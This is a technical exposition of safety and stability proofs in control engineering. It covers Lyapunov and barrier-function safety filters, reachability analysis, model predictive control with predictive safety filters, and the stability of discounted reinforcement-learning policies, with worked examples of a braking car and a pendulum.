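Artstein's theorem also rules out smooth control Lyapunov functions for some ordinary machines. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* gives the example of a shopping cart, which can reach any position but cannot move sideways. A cart directly beside its target has to turn left or right first. Somewhere the steering rule must switch abruptly between the two, which a continuous controller cannot do.

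### Where the function comes from

For a stable linear loop, some quadratic function V = xᵀPx always serves as a Lyapunov function, and solving a linear matrix inequality gives the matrix P. Engineers extend this method to nonlinear systems by linearizing near the target and restricting the guarantee to a small enough level set of V. Wabersich and colleagues do this for their pendulum, choosing a level set that respects the limits on angle, speed and torque. The resulting ellipse certifies recovery from rest only up to a lean of about 4 degrees, although the motor could recover the pendulum from more than 8.

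*Sum-of-squares programming* handles models whose equations are polynomials. The software tries to write the reduction in V as a sum of terms that obviously can't be negative. The one-variable example is small enough to do by hand:

V(x) − V(next x) = [x(0.5 − x)]² + 2x²(0.25 − x²)

The first term is a square, and the second is non-negative as long as x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Anyone can confirm the identity by multiplying it out, without trusting the software that found it. The search becomes slow as the number of variables and the degree of the polynomials increase, and a failed search doesn't show that the loop is unstable.

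Vladimir Zubov's equation can be used to find the exact region of attraction. Its solution is a function v that is 0 at the target and changes along the motion at the rate −φ(x) × (1 − v), where φ is positive away from the target. Under mild conditions, the region of attraction is exactly the set where v is below 1. For example, if the rate of change of x is −x + x³, then v = x² solves the equation with φ = 2x², and v reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, the ends of the region. Solutions this simple are rare. With several state variables, Zubov's equation is a partial differential equation that engineers can usually solve only approximately. Some researchers now train neural networks to propose Lyapunov functions, but the proposed functions still have to be checked.

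### Barrier functions and the smallest change

A decreasing Lyapunov function guarantees more than safety requires. It keeps the state from leaving S, but also from leaving any smaller level set inside S, so the state can never move to a higher level. This is too restrictive for an agent that has to explore or a robot that has to make deliveries, since both need to move more freely within S.

A *barrier function* h, non-negative exactly on the safe set, provides it. The action must satisfy

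rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number, the decay rate. Deep inside the set h is large, and it may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary not at all. Wabersich and colleagues describe the effect as "braking".

The proof compares h with the worst permitted case, in which h always falls as fast as the condition allows. In that case h equals h(0) × e^(−αt), which is never negative. Any other permitted motion keeps h on or above this curve. For a system that moves in steps, the condition becomes h(next x) ≥ (1 − α) × h(x) with α between 0 and 1, and h again stays non-negative.

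The safety filter built on this condition applies the permitted action closest to the agent's proposal. In a control-affine model the condition is linear in the action, so finding this action is a small *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. The filter needs the model, the barrier and the proposed action, but no information about how the agent chose it.

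For the car and the wall, h is the margin, distance − v²/16. If the car brakes at a metres per second squared, the distance shrinks at the rate v and the stopping distance v²/16 shrinks at the rate v × a/8. With a decay rate of 0.5, the condition is

−v + v × a/8 ≥ −0.5h, or a ≥ 8 − 4h/v

At 20 m/s and 35 m from the wall, h is 10 and the car must brake at 6 m/s² or more. At the same speed, the minimum braking falls to 4 m/s² at 45 m and to zero at 65 m. If the agent requests 2 m/s² of braking at 35 m, the filter raises it to 6 m/s², but it leaves a request for 7 m/s² unchanged. At 75 m the agent may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². An agent that always requests full acceleration eventually approaches the wall ever more slowly without touching it.

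If the filter waited until the margin was zero, it would first intervene at 25 m and would immediately have to brake at the full 8 m/s². Decay rates of 0.5 and 2 certify the same safe set, but with a rate of 2 the car needs no braking yet at 35 m and the braking comes on more abruptly later.

The required braking never exceeds 8 m/s² while h is non-negative, because the margin already accounts for the strength of the brakes. A barrier designed without that limit can require more braking than the car has. If the designer starts from the distance alone, its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the braking, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, describe the usual solution, which is to build a second function from the distance and its rate of change. For the car,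 this could be 0.5 × distance − v, so the speed in metres per second may not exceed half the distance in metres. But to stay within this rule at 40 m and 20 m/s, the car would have to brake at 10 m/s², and its brakes can deliver only 8 m/s².

Wabersich and colleagues call finding barrier functions under input limits an open research question. For the pendulum, they derived one by hand, and it certifies a slightly larger ellipse than the Lyapunov function does. With the Lyapunov ellipse, they used a filter that switched to a backup controller at the boundary, and the torque jumped rapidly back and forth, whereas the barrier filter changed the torque smoothly.

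### Computing the largest safe set

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds the largest safe set. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest distance to the limits that the system will ever reach if the controller does everything it can to avoid them. The safe set contains every state with a value of zero or more, since a negative value means that a violation is unavoidable.

For the car, this value is the margin, the distance that remains after full braking. Few systems allow such a short derivation. Normally a computer solves a partial differential equation numerically on a grid of states, working backwards from the violations.

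Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points for the pendulum, and the calculation took about a minute on a laptop. Because the result is approximate, they kept only states with a value of at least 0.02. With their parameters, the Lyapunov ellipse covers about 17 per cent of the states that respect the limits, measured by area in the plane of angle and angular speed. The barrier ellipse covers about 19 per cent and the largest safe set about half. In their simulations, the filters with the largest safe sets also changed the requested torque the least.

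But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 points per variable, two variables need about 10,000 points and six need about 10¹². A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates make twelve variables, which would need about 10²⁴ points, more than any computer can store. Engineers therefore look for ways to split the problem. One group divided a small drone's autonomous back-flip into a rotation, a free fall with the motors off and a recovery, and computed sets of pitch angles and pitch rates for each phase.

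Researchers have also replaced the grid with neural networks, but the networks' output is not yet a certificate. Where the grid calculation is feasible, the value function can replace the barrier in the filter, which then keeps the largest safe set and intervenes smoothly. A hand-made barrier takes much less computation but generally certifies a smaller set.

### Disturbances

*Input-to-state stability* extends Lyapunov's method to loops that something keeps pushing. Schoellig and colleagues write it as

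distance at step k ≤ β(initial distance, k) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The first term fades with time, so the second limits how far the state can remain from the target in the long run. To prove this bound, the designer shows that each step changes V by at most −α₃(distance) + σ(disturbance), where α₃ and σ are increasing functions that are zero at zero. V then falls whenever the state is far enough from the target that α₃(distance) exceeds σ(disturbance). In the linear loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), a disturbance of at most 0.1 leaves the state within 0.2 of the target in the long run.

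In a nonlinear loop this may hold only for small disturbances. Add a constant disturbance w to the earlier example, so that x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + x(k)² + w. With w = 0.05, the state settles at about 0.14 instead of zero, and the threshold above which it escapes drops from 0.5 to about 0.36. At w = 0.0625 the settling point and the escape threshold meet at 0.25. With any larger w, the state diverges from every start, including the target itself. A stability proof for the loop without disturbances does not reveal this limit on w.

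Barriers need a similar extension, called a robust barrier, which satisfies the barrier condition under the worst disturbance within a stated bound. With the earlier allowance of 1 m/s² for slopes and gusts, h becomes distance − v²/14 and the filter's rule becomes a ≥ 8 − 3.5h/v. The two filters compare as follows at 20 m/s.

| Distance to the wall | Braking required, no disturbance | Braking required, robust |
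|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 6 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² |
| 45 m | 4 m/s² | 5.1 m/s² |
| 65 m | none | 1.6 m/s² |

The robust filter intervenes on dry, level roads too, where it doesn't need to.

Even an ordinary barrier function tolerates some disturbance. Outside the safe set h is negative, so the barrier condition requires h to rise, which brings the system back. If the disturbance is bounded, the state then stays within a slightly larger set. Engineers call this *input-to-state safety*. Wabersich and colleagues describe a semi-trailer truck whose filter was designed on this principle because the model left out much of the braking system's behaviour. The tolerance depends on spare actuator strength. The car has none, so outside its safe set no braking can make h rise.

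If the disturbance has no upper bound, as with normally distributed noise, the proofs generally become statements about probabilities or averages. Schoellig and colleagues give a version in which V falls on average, apart from a constant c that represents the noise. This version bounds the long-run average cost by c, but a single run may still stray far from the target.

### Safe and stuck

A barrier filter can also stop a system from reaching a target it would otherwise have reached. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show this with a very simple robot, a point in the plane that moves in whatever direction the controller chooses. Its target is the origin, and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred 3 units above it. The controller must satisfy the barrier condition at every moment,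 but it only has to reduce the Lyapunov function V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂² as far as safety allows.

A robot that comes down from above gets stuck at the top of the obstacle. To get round, it has to move sideways, and V weights sideways distance six times as heavily as vertical distance. V is 10.1 at the top and would rise above 12 on the way round before falling. The top is an *equilibrium*, a resting point, and it is asymptotically stable, so small disturbances don't free the robot. In the paper's simulation, even a robot that started well to one side, at (4, 4), failed to reach the target.

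To remedy this, Reis and colleagues rotate V about the target when the robot comes near the obstacle, so that the pull towards the target never points straight into the obstacle. In simulation, the robots then reached the target. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, object that this method assumes, without proof, that its quadratic program always has a solution. Their own modification needs no assumptions beyond those of the original program. It provably removes all unwanted resting points in the interior of the safe set and one type on the boundary, and it makes the target locally stable. The other type of boundary point can remain, so a robot may still get stuck against an obstacle.

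No continuous controller can remove the problem completely when there is an obstacle to go round. Sontag illustrates why with a dog that wants to reach a cat behind a barrier. The dog goes left from some starting points and right from others, so its decision must jump somewhere in between. This follows from a theorem of John Milnor's, which implies that a region of attraction under a continuous controller can't have a hole in it. The best outcome in such cases, according to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026), is a single unwanted resting point that is unstable. A robot would get stuck there only if it approached along an exact line, and in practice almost any disturbance would push it off.

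Kiss and colleagues find that a filtered loop can oscillate or diverge while staying safe, even without obstacles. They study a linear system with two state variables, a stable controller and one straight-line limit. In their standard form, the system is a mass on a damped spring, with position q and velocity v, and the limit is v + k × q + d ≥ 0. If k is positive, the filtered loop converges to the target from every start, whatever the decay rate. If k is zero, it still converges, but the return from far away can take a very long time.

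When k is negative, the limit counts some states as safe even though the mass can only move further from the target while obeying it. With k = −0.5 and d = 1, the limit requires v to be at least 0.5q − 1. Past q = 2, the mass must therefore keep moving away, and the required speed grows with q. At q = 3, for example, it must move away at 0.5 or more. No controller could bring the mass back from there without breaking the limit, so the fault lies in the limit.

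The filter can itself cause failures. When the mass moves outward, h shrinks, and the filter slows the decrease by pushing the mass further outward, which adds energy to the swing. A lower decay rate makes the filter act earlier. With light damping (a damping ratio of 0.1) and a decay rate below about 0.30, the starting states that recover form a closed region around the target, and swings that begin just outside it grow until the mass escapes. Above that rate, the closed boundary disappears, although some starting states still fail. Lowering the decay rate as a precaution can therefore make recovery worse.

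An engineer can check the sign of k from the model before building anything. However, the result holds only for systems with two state variables. Kiss and colleagues cite an example with four state variables in which the loop oscillates, although it would be stable if the filter were always active or always inactive. For linear systems in general, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which the filtered loop has unwanted resting points, diverges, or converges from every starting state. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) avoids the interaction by using a controller that is both safe and stabilising, so the filter never has to intervene. This helps little if the filter is meant to allow an arbitrary learned policy.

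Chen and colleagues keep the filter active and tune it together with the controller. Their algorithm adjusts the controller's gains, the decay rate and the weights that define the "closest" action, and scores each setting by how well simulated runs approach the target. At every iteration the unfiltered controller provably remains stable, and the barrier keeps the system safe. In their obstacle examples, the tuning also removed unwanted stable resting points, but only the simulations support this result, not the proof.

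## Proofs about model predictive control and predictive safety filters

A barrier filter needs a function, found in advance, that covers every state the system might reach. Model predictive control postpones most of that work until the system is running. The computer then searches only from the current state for a sequence of actions that respects the limits.

### What the computer solves at every step

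The planned actions p(0), p(1), …, p(N−1) form the *plan*, and its length N is the *horizon*. Starting from the measured state x, the model f predicts the states z(0), z(1), …, z(N) that the plan would produce. The computer then solves this problem:

minimise c(z(0), p(0)) + … + c(z(N−1), p(N−1)) + F(z(N))

subject to

- z(0) = x, and z(i+1) = f(z(i), p(i)) at every step
- every z(i) respects the limits on the state, and every p(i) the limits of the actuators.

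Here c is the cost of one step, which usually grows with the distance from the target and the size of the action. The *terminal cost* F stands in for the costs after the plan ends.

The controller carries out p(0), measures the new state and solves the problem again from there. Engineers call this *receding-horizon control* because the end of the plan moves ahead with the system. The controller discards the other N−1 actions because it chose them for predicted states. If a gust shifts the car, p(1) may not suit its actual position.

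Replanning makes model predictive control a feedback method, but it complicates the proofs. The system never follows any plan to its end, so a plan that stays within every limit for N steps doesn't guarantee that the system will stay within them.

### A plan that ends too early

Suppose the car from the earlier examples plans one second ahead. At 20 m/s and 21 m from the wall, a plan without braking is valid, because the car covers only 20 m in that second. At 20 m from the wall, full braking is still a valid plan, because it covers 16 m in one second. But stopping takes 25 m, so the crash is already unavoidable. After about 0.4 seconds of full braking, the computer finds no valid one-second plan. The planning problem has become *infeasible*, although the model was exact and the software made no mistake.

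A longer horizon helps. If the plan lasts at least one step longer than the longest stop the car might need, the computer always detects the danger in time. That means a plan of a little over 2.5 seconds at 20 m/s and a little over 5 seconds at 40 m/s. An aircraft can't stop, so there is no obvious plan length that would guarantee the same.

The usual solution is to require the plan's final state, z(N), to lie in a *terminal set*, a set of permitted states that the system never leaves under a known simple controller. Wabersich and colleagues note that a single resting point is enough. For the car, the terminal set could be "standing still in front of the wall", with a terminal controller that keeps the brakes on.

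With one-second plans, this car cannot drive faster than 8 m/s, because it must be able to stop within the plan. The designer can lengthen the plan to 2.5 seconds, which allows 20 m/s, or enlarge the terminal set. If the terminal set contains every state with distance ≥ v²/16, even a one-step plan permits every safe state. Computing a larger terminal set before operation therefore reduces the planning needed while the car is driving.

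Wabersich and colleagues' ellipse for their pendulum covers about 23 per cent of the permitted states. If the pendulum starts at rest, the ellipse includes only leans of up to about 5 degrees. With plans of 20 steps (one second), the set of states from which a valid plan exists grew to almost the largest possible safe set.

The terminal set is often the hardest part to find. In robot navigation it depends on the obstacles, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that a set computed for one environment may not be valid in another. Some controllers avoid the optimisation by generating many random plans and averaging the better ones. According to *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026), these controllers generally have no guarantee that a valid plan will remain available. The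 random sample may miss every valid plan, and an average of valid plans can itself be invalid, for example when one plan passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right.

### Shifting the old plan

A terminal set allows a short proof of *recursive feasibility*, which means that if a valid plan exists now, one will exist at every later step.

1. At the current step, the computer has a valid plan p(0), …, p(N−1), which ends at z(N) in the terminal set.
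2. The controller applies p(0). If the model is exact, the new state is z(1).
3. For the next step, take the remaining actions p(1), …, p(N−1) and append the terminal controller's action at z(N).
4. This candidate is valid. The computer has already checked the states up to z(N), and the appended action keeps the system in the terminal set.

The same argument applies at every later step. The computer may well find a better plan than the candidate, but the proof requires only that the candidate exist.

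Stability requires a condition on the terminal cost. In the terminal set, each step under the terminal controller must reduce F by at least the cost of that step:

F(next z) ≤ F(z) − c(z, terminal action)

Let V(x) be the cost of the best plan from x. The candidate saves the cost of the step just taken and adds one step at the end, which the condition on F pays for. It therefore costs at most V(x) − c(x, p(0)). The best new plan costs no more than the candidate, so

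V(next x) ≤ V(x) − c(x, p(0))

The optimal cost falls at every step until the system reaches the target, so the cost is a Lyapunov function. *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) surveys stability proofs of this kind. Nobody has to guess the function, because the computer evaluates it each time it solves the optimization problem.

The system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) illustrates the effect of the terminal cost F. Suppose each step costs x² + u² and the controller plans one step ahead. Without a terminal cost, the optimal action is always zero, and the state doubles at every step. With F = 5x², the optimal action is −1.67x, and the state shrinks to a third at each step. F satisfies the condition because, under the terminal controller u = −1.5x, it falls by 3.75x² per step, which is more than the step's cost of 3.25x².

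If this system's input can't exceed 1 in magnitude, the terminal controller works only for states up to 0.67. A one-step plan can end in that range from states up to 0.83, and a two-step plan can do so from states up to 0.92. Each further step halves the remaining gap to 1, beyond which no controller can recover the system.

For nonlinear models, the software often can't find the best plan in time, or can't confirm that it has. The stability argument requires only a plan whose cost is no higher than the candidate's. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, therefore start the software from the candidate and fall back on it if the search finds nothing better. They prove that the loop is still asymptotically stable under one additional condition near the target.

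### Proofs with no room for error

Both proofs assume that the state moves exactly as predicted. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) shows that some predictive controllers that are stable under this assumption become unstable under arbitrarily small disturbances. An earlier conference version, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces such failures to limits on the state and to terminal constraints combined with short horizons.

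A small example shows how the terminal constraint can cause this. The system has two state variables, a and b, and an action u between 0 and 1. Its target is a = b = 0, and r = √(a² + b²) is the distance from it. Each step gives

next a = a × (1 − u) and next b = r × u

The plan is two steps long and must end exactly at the target, and each step adds r² to the objective the controller minimizes. If a is not zero, only one plan ends at the target. Its first action is 1, which removes a and moves the whole distance into b, and its second is 0, which removes b. If a is zero, the optimal plan applies 0 and arrives at once. The controller therefore reaches the target within two steps from every start.

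Now suppose a disturbance adds 0.001 to a after every step. At a = 0.001 and b = 1, a is not zero, so the controller applies u = 1. This would leave a at zero, but the disturbance returns it to 0.001, so the controller applies u = 1 at every step. The state never gets closer to the target and slowly moves away from it. A disturbance a million times smaller has the same effect.

The controller fails because its action jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a is nonzero, and the optimal cost roughly doubles at the same point. Such jumps are common in predictive control, as Teel notes in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*. They aren't always harmful, but a stability proof for the undisturbed loop doesn't establish whether they are.

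The problem in this example can be fixed by replacing the requirement that the plan end exactly at the target with a terminal cost of 2r². Even a one-step plan then reduces the distance to the target by at least 29 per cent per step from any state. With the disturbance of 0.001, the system stays within 0.0034 of the target in the long run.

Grimm and colleagues also identified conditions that rule out such failures, and Allan and colleagues summarise them. If the model is continuous, a continuous control law or a continuous optimal cost is enough. Controllers with a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear constraints are always robust to some extent.

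Allan and colleagues prove robustness even for some controllers whose optimal cost is discontinuous. They require a continuous model and continuous costs, bounded actions, and no hard limits on the state except at the end of the plan. The terminal set must be a region around the target where F stays below some positive level, and F must satisfy the condition from the stability proof. The terminal controller then moves states from the edge of this region into its interior, so the shifted plan ends some distance inside the edge. A small disturbance reduces that distance without invalidating the plan.

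The theorem establishes that the loop tolerates disturbances and measurement errors up to some size, but it doesn't give the size. An engineer who knows that gusts reach 15 m/s therefore can't tell from the theorem alone whether the loop tolerates them.

### Tubes and tightened limits

*Robust* predictive control starts from a stated bound on the disturbance. Consider a cart on a rail that moves by the commanded distance at each step but may slip by up to 10 cm:

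x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with w between −0.1 and 0.1 m

After 20 steps, the slips could add up to 2 m in either direction, so no fixed 20-step plan is certain to keep the cart on a 3 m rail.

But the cart can correct itself along the way, and the plan can allow for this. If the action at each step is the planned one minus half the current deviation from the planned position, the deviation halves at every step before the next slip adds at most 10 cm. The deviation is at most 10 cm after one step, 15 cm after two and 17.5 cm after three, and it never exceeds 20 cm. The planned path together with these margins is called a *tube*, and the cart stays inside it whatever the slips are.

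The computer still plans for a cart that doesn't slip, but with tighter limits. The planned position must stay 10 cm from the end of the rail after one step, 15 cm after two, and so on. The planned action must also leave up to 10 cm of travel per step for corrections.

Recursive feasibility still holds because the margins grow along the plan. After a slip, the cart isn't where the old plan predicted, so the shifted plan has to start from a slightly different position. The correction reduces this deviation to at most 10 × 0.5ⁱ cm after i steps. The margin grows by exactly that amount between steps i and i+1 of the old plan, so the shifted plan still keeps the required margins. The terminal set needs the same kind of margin.

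This method makes the controller cautious. The guarantee usually lapses if a disturbance exceeds its bound, so engineers tend to choose large bounds, as Allan and colleagues observe. A more ambitious method picks the plan with the lowest cost under the worst possible disturbance, but it takes a great deal of computation and, by their account, often performs poorly.

### When no valid plan exists

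A disturbance larger than the bound can push the system into a state with no valid plan, which leaves the controller with no action to apply.

*Soft constraints* avoid this. They let the computer exceed a limit by an amount s ≥ 0, called the *slack*, but add a penalty to the objective it minimizes. A penalty proportional to s can be *exact*, meaning that if its weight is large enough, the computer exceeds a limit only when it can't avoid doing so. Suppose the objective is (x − 2)² and x may not exceed 1. With a penalty of at least 2s, the minimum is at x = 1, as with the hard limit. With a penalty of 100s² instead, it is at about x = 1.01, because for a tiny violation the penalty is smaller than the reduction in (x − 2)². Schoellig and colleagues therefore recommend a linear term for exactness and a quadratic one to discourage large violations.

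Softening the constraints ensures there is always an action to apply, but it can't prevent a crash when a car is already too close to the wall to stop. Even when recovery is possible, Wabersich and colleagues warn that the slack may not shrink to zero as the system runs.

In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) design a soft-constrained problem that provably makes the state converge to the set where a plan without violations exists. They tighten the limits and use a barrier function for the terminal set. The optimal penalty then behaves like a barrier function for the whole problem.

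### From controller to filter

The recursive feasibility proof never mentions the cost c. A designer can therefore replace the cost with anything at all and keep the safety guarantee. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, used this freedom to build a *predictive safety filter* for learning agents. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the computer solves

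minimise the distance between p(0) and the proposed action

subject to the same constraints as before, including the terminal set. If some valid plan begins with the agent's action, the distance is zero and the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise it applies the closest action from which a valid plan still exists. The agent can be any learning algorithm, or a student driver.

The rest of the plan is only a backup. Suppose the car can change its braking every half second and is 36 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The agent proposes not to brake. Half a second later the car will be 26 m from the wall and still able to stop in 25 m, so the filter lets it coast. At 26 m the agent proposes the same, but coasting would leave 16 m, so the filter brakes at about 7.1 m/s², the least that keeps a full stop possible. A barrier filter with a decay rate of 0.5 would already have been braking at 5.8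 m/s² at 36 m.

In this example the predictive filter intervenes late and forcefully, but in Wabersich and colleagues' pendulum simulation, the one-second filter anticipated the limits and changed the torque smoothly.

The stability proof for model predictive control does not carry over to predictive safety filters, because it depends on the controller's cost function. A filtered agent that never proposes useful actions stays safe but makes no progress on its task.

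Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 version places a weaker condition on the terminal set. From any state in it, the terminal controller must satisfy the limits forever, but the system may leave the set. The shifted plan may then end outside the terminal set, and the problem can become infeasible even with a perfect model. If it does, the filter keeps the last valid plan and plans only over its remaining steps, still choosing the action closest to the agent's at each step. When no steps remain, the terminal controller takes over. Normal filtering resumes as soon as a full-length plan exists again.

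### Work before operation and during it

A predictive filter needs less preparation than the other filters but more computing power while it runs. The comparison below draws on work by Schoellig and colleagues and by Wabersich and colleagues.

| Filter | Before operation | At every step | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Find a barrier function that respects the actuator limits | Solve for one action under one constraint | Usually smaller than the largest |
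| Reachability | Compute a value for every point on a grid of states | Evaluate the stored value | The largest, apart from numerical error |
| Predictive | Find a small terminal set and its controller | Solve for a whole plan | Approaches the largest as the horizon grows |

For a drone with twelve state variables and four motors, a 20-step plan consists of 80 motor commands and 240 predicted state values. That is a lot to compute many times a second, but a reachability grid for the same drone would be too large for any computer to store. A barrier filter has to choose only four motor commands at each step, once someone has found the barrier.

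With a linear model and linear constraints, the predictive filter solves a quadratic program, which can be done quickly and reliably. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this program as the starting point for a filter produced by reinforcement learning. With a nonlinear model, the problem is generally non-convex, and the solver may fail to find a valid plan even when one exists. For the pendulum, the predictive filter needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the other filters.

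Shortening the horizon reduces this work but shrinks the safe set. Among the filters that Wabersich and colleagues compared, the predictive one changed the requested torque least when it planned 20 steps ahead and most when it planned 2. For reference, they also computed an ideal filter that was given all future requests in advance. It overrode the torque only during the first two seconds, which put the pendulum in a position where every later request could be followed. This is impossible for a filter that receives each action only when the agent proposes it.

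### Filters with a learned model

A filter can also learn its model from data, instead of getting it from the designer, as long as the learned model comes with a bound on its error. The filter then treats the model error as a disturbance within that bound and plans with tubes.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) start from a probability distribution over possible models. Their filter plans with the average model, and the true state stays within a tube around the plan with a chosen probability. The tube widens along the plan. A plan may enter a region with little data only if the model's error there is small enough for the tube. The agent can therefore explore such regions cautiously, and the filter permits more exploration as data accumulate.

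The chosen probability applies to the entire run, which is much stricter than applying it to each step. A filter that is safe with probability 99.9 per cent at each step, independently of the other steps, would complete 1,000 steps without a violation only 37 per cent of the time.

The type of model determines how far to trust the bound. Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance, becomes overconfident if those functions don't suit the system. Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown function together with its uncertainty, are more flexible, but they still rely on assumptions about the function's smoothness and the noise. They also become slow with large data sets.

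Neural networks cope with more data, and Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, built a filter called UPSi around them. It trains several networks on the same data, and each predicts the next state and the size of the random noise. Where data are scarce, the networks disagree. The filter measures certainty as

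noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the disagreement)

averaged over the state variables. If the noise variance is 1 and the disagreement variance 0.25, the certainty is 0.8. Every state in the tube, with its action, must exceed a chosen threshold. Without this rule, the software could find "safe" plans in regions where the model is simply wrong.

In one dimension, the tube's half-width at the next step is the sum of three parts: the current half-width scaled by the dynamics, the new noise, and an allowance for the error from linearizing the dynamics. Part of that allowance grows with the square of the half-width, which limits how much noise the method can handle. Suppose the dynamics halve deviations at each step and the allowance equals the squared half-width. The half-width then follows the same equation as the disturbed loop in the Lyapunov examples. If the noise is above 0.0625,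 the half-width grows without limit and no long plan can be certified.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every possible future state, assuming that wherever certainty is above the threshold, the networks don't underestimate the noise and their error is negligible on average. Agreement between the networks suggests that these assumptions hold but doesn't prove it, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. The proof also requires known bounds on how sharply the dynamics and the noise can change.

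Given those bounds, 100,000 simulated runs of a pole on a cart stayed inside the tube. In the trials with learning agents, Frauenknecht and colleagues left out the allowance for curvature and the correction of deviations, which they acknowledge breaks the formal guarantee.

### Policies that propose several manoeuvres

Some learned policies output several candidate manoeuvres, such as parking on the left or on the right, and give each a weight. A filter that stays close to the highest-weighted manoeuvre gets stuck if something blocks that manoeuvre. Averaging the candidates is no better, since the average of left and right may lead straight into an obstacle between them.

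Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, turn the candidates into a probability distribution over whole trajectories, with a peak at each manoeuvre. The filter picks the valid trajectory with the highest probability density. This keeps the chosen trajectory near one of the peaks, and the filter can switch to a different peak when the preferred one is blocked. It solves one optimization problem per step, however many candidates there are.

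The experiments simulated parking with four candidate manoeuvres and two-second plans. In 50 scenarios, a wall blocked the side that the policy initially preferred. The new filter parked the car in all 50. A filter for the top candidate alone never succeeded, and neither did one that filtered each candidate separately and chose the result with the best predicted reward. In 50 scenarios without the wall, the new filter succeeded 49 times, the top-candidate filter 50 times and the separate-candidate filter 17 times. None of the filters caused a collision.

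The new filter took about 80 milliseconds per step on a fast desktop computer, within the simulation's time step of 100 milliseconds. Filtering the candidates separately took 237 milliseconds with the wall and 351 without it.

Jun and Joa also prove a bound on how much reward the agent can lose because of the filter. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the bound improves on the obvious worst case only if the filter changes the policy very little. For a policy with normally distributed actions, a shift of about 1 per cent of their standard deviation is already too much.

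The filter has no terminal set, and Jun and Joa state that recursive feasibility is not guaranteed. Their simulation would be unlikely to expose the problem, because the simulated car can go from 3 m/s to a standstill in one 0.1-second step, so it can always stop. Braking at 8 m/s², it would need almost four steps and 56 cm. Jun and Joa leave terminal sets and backup policies to future work.

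## Proofs about agents that maximise long-run reward

The stability proof for model predictive control relies on the cost of the best plan falling at every step. A reinforcement learning agent also optimises a long-run total, but its value function can be used to prove stability in the same way only if the agent gives enough weight to the future and its reward favours settling at the target. Otherwise, even a perfectly trained agent can drive the system away from the target.

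### When the value function falls

A cost is a reward with the opposite sign. Suppose each step costs c(x), including any charge for the action, and this cost is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Without discounting, the total cost V(x) that a policy collects from state x is the cost of the next step plus the total from the state after it:

V(x) = c(x) + V(next x)

Every step therefore lowers V by c(x). If V is finite everywhere and small near the target, it is a Lyapunov function and the loop converges. Many learning algorithms already estimate V, so training would produce a candidate certificate.

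A discount factor γ changes the equation to V(x) = c(x) + γ × V(next x), which rearranges to

V(next x) − V(x) = ((1 − γ) × V(x) − c(x)) / γ

With discounting, V falls only where the present cost c(x) is greater than (1 − γ) × V(x), a weighted average of the present cost and all future costs, with weights that shrink by the factor γ at each step. If the state keeps moving away from the target, its costs keep growing, so the present cost is below this average and V rises.

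*Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) gives a sufficient condition for stability when a controller minimises discounted cost. The loop is asymptotically stable if, in every state, the optimal discounted cost V is at most C times the lowest possible cost of the next step, for some constant C below 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, C must be below 100.

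### A perfect policy that diverges

Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, illustrate the problem with a system that also appeared among the predictive control examples, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), where each step costs x² + u². The optimal value function has the form V = Px². In each state, the agent picks the u that minimises

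x² + u² + γP × (2x + u)²

With m = γP, the best action is −2mx/(1 + m), which takes the state to 2x/(1 + m). Substituting this action into the equation for V gives m² + (1 − 5γ)m − γ = 0. The state shrinks only if m is greater than 1, and m equals 1 exactly when γ = 1/3.

| Discount factor | Best action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.78x | 1.22x |
| 1/3 | −x | x |
| 0.9 | −1.58x | 0.42x |
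| 1 | −1.62x | 0.38x |

With a discount factor of 0.25, the agent's policy is optimal even though it lets the state grow forever. Starting from x = 1, the policy costs 2.56 in total, compared with 2.67 for holding the state still and 3.47 for halving it at every step. The undiscounted cost grows by a factor of 1.49 per step, but discounting multiplies it by a further 0.25 each step, so the total stays small.

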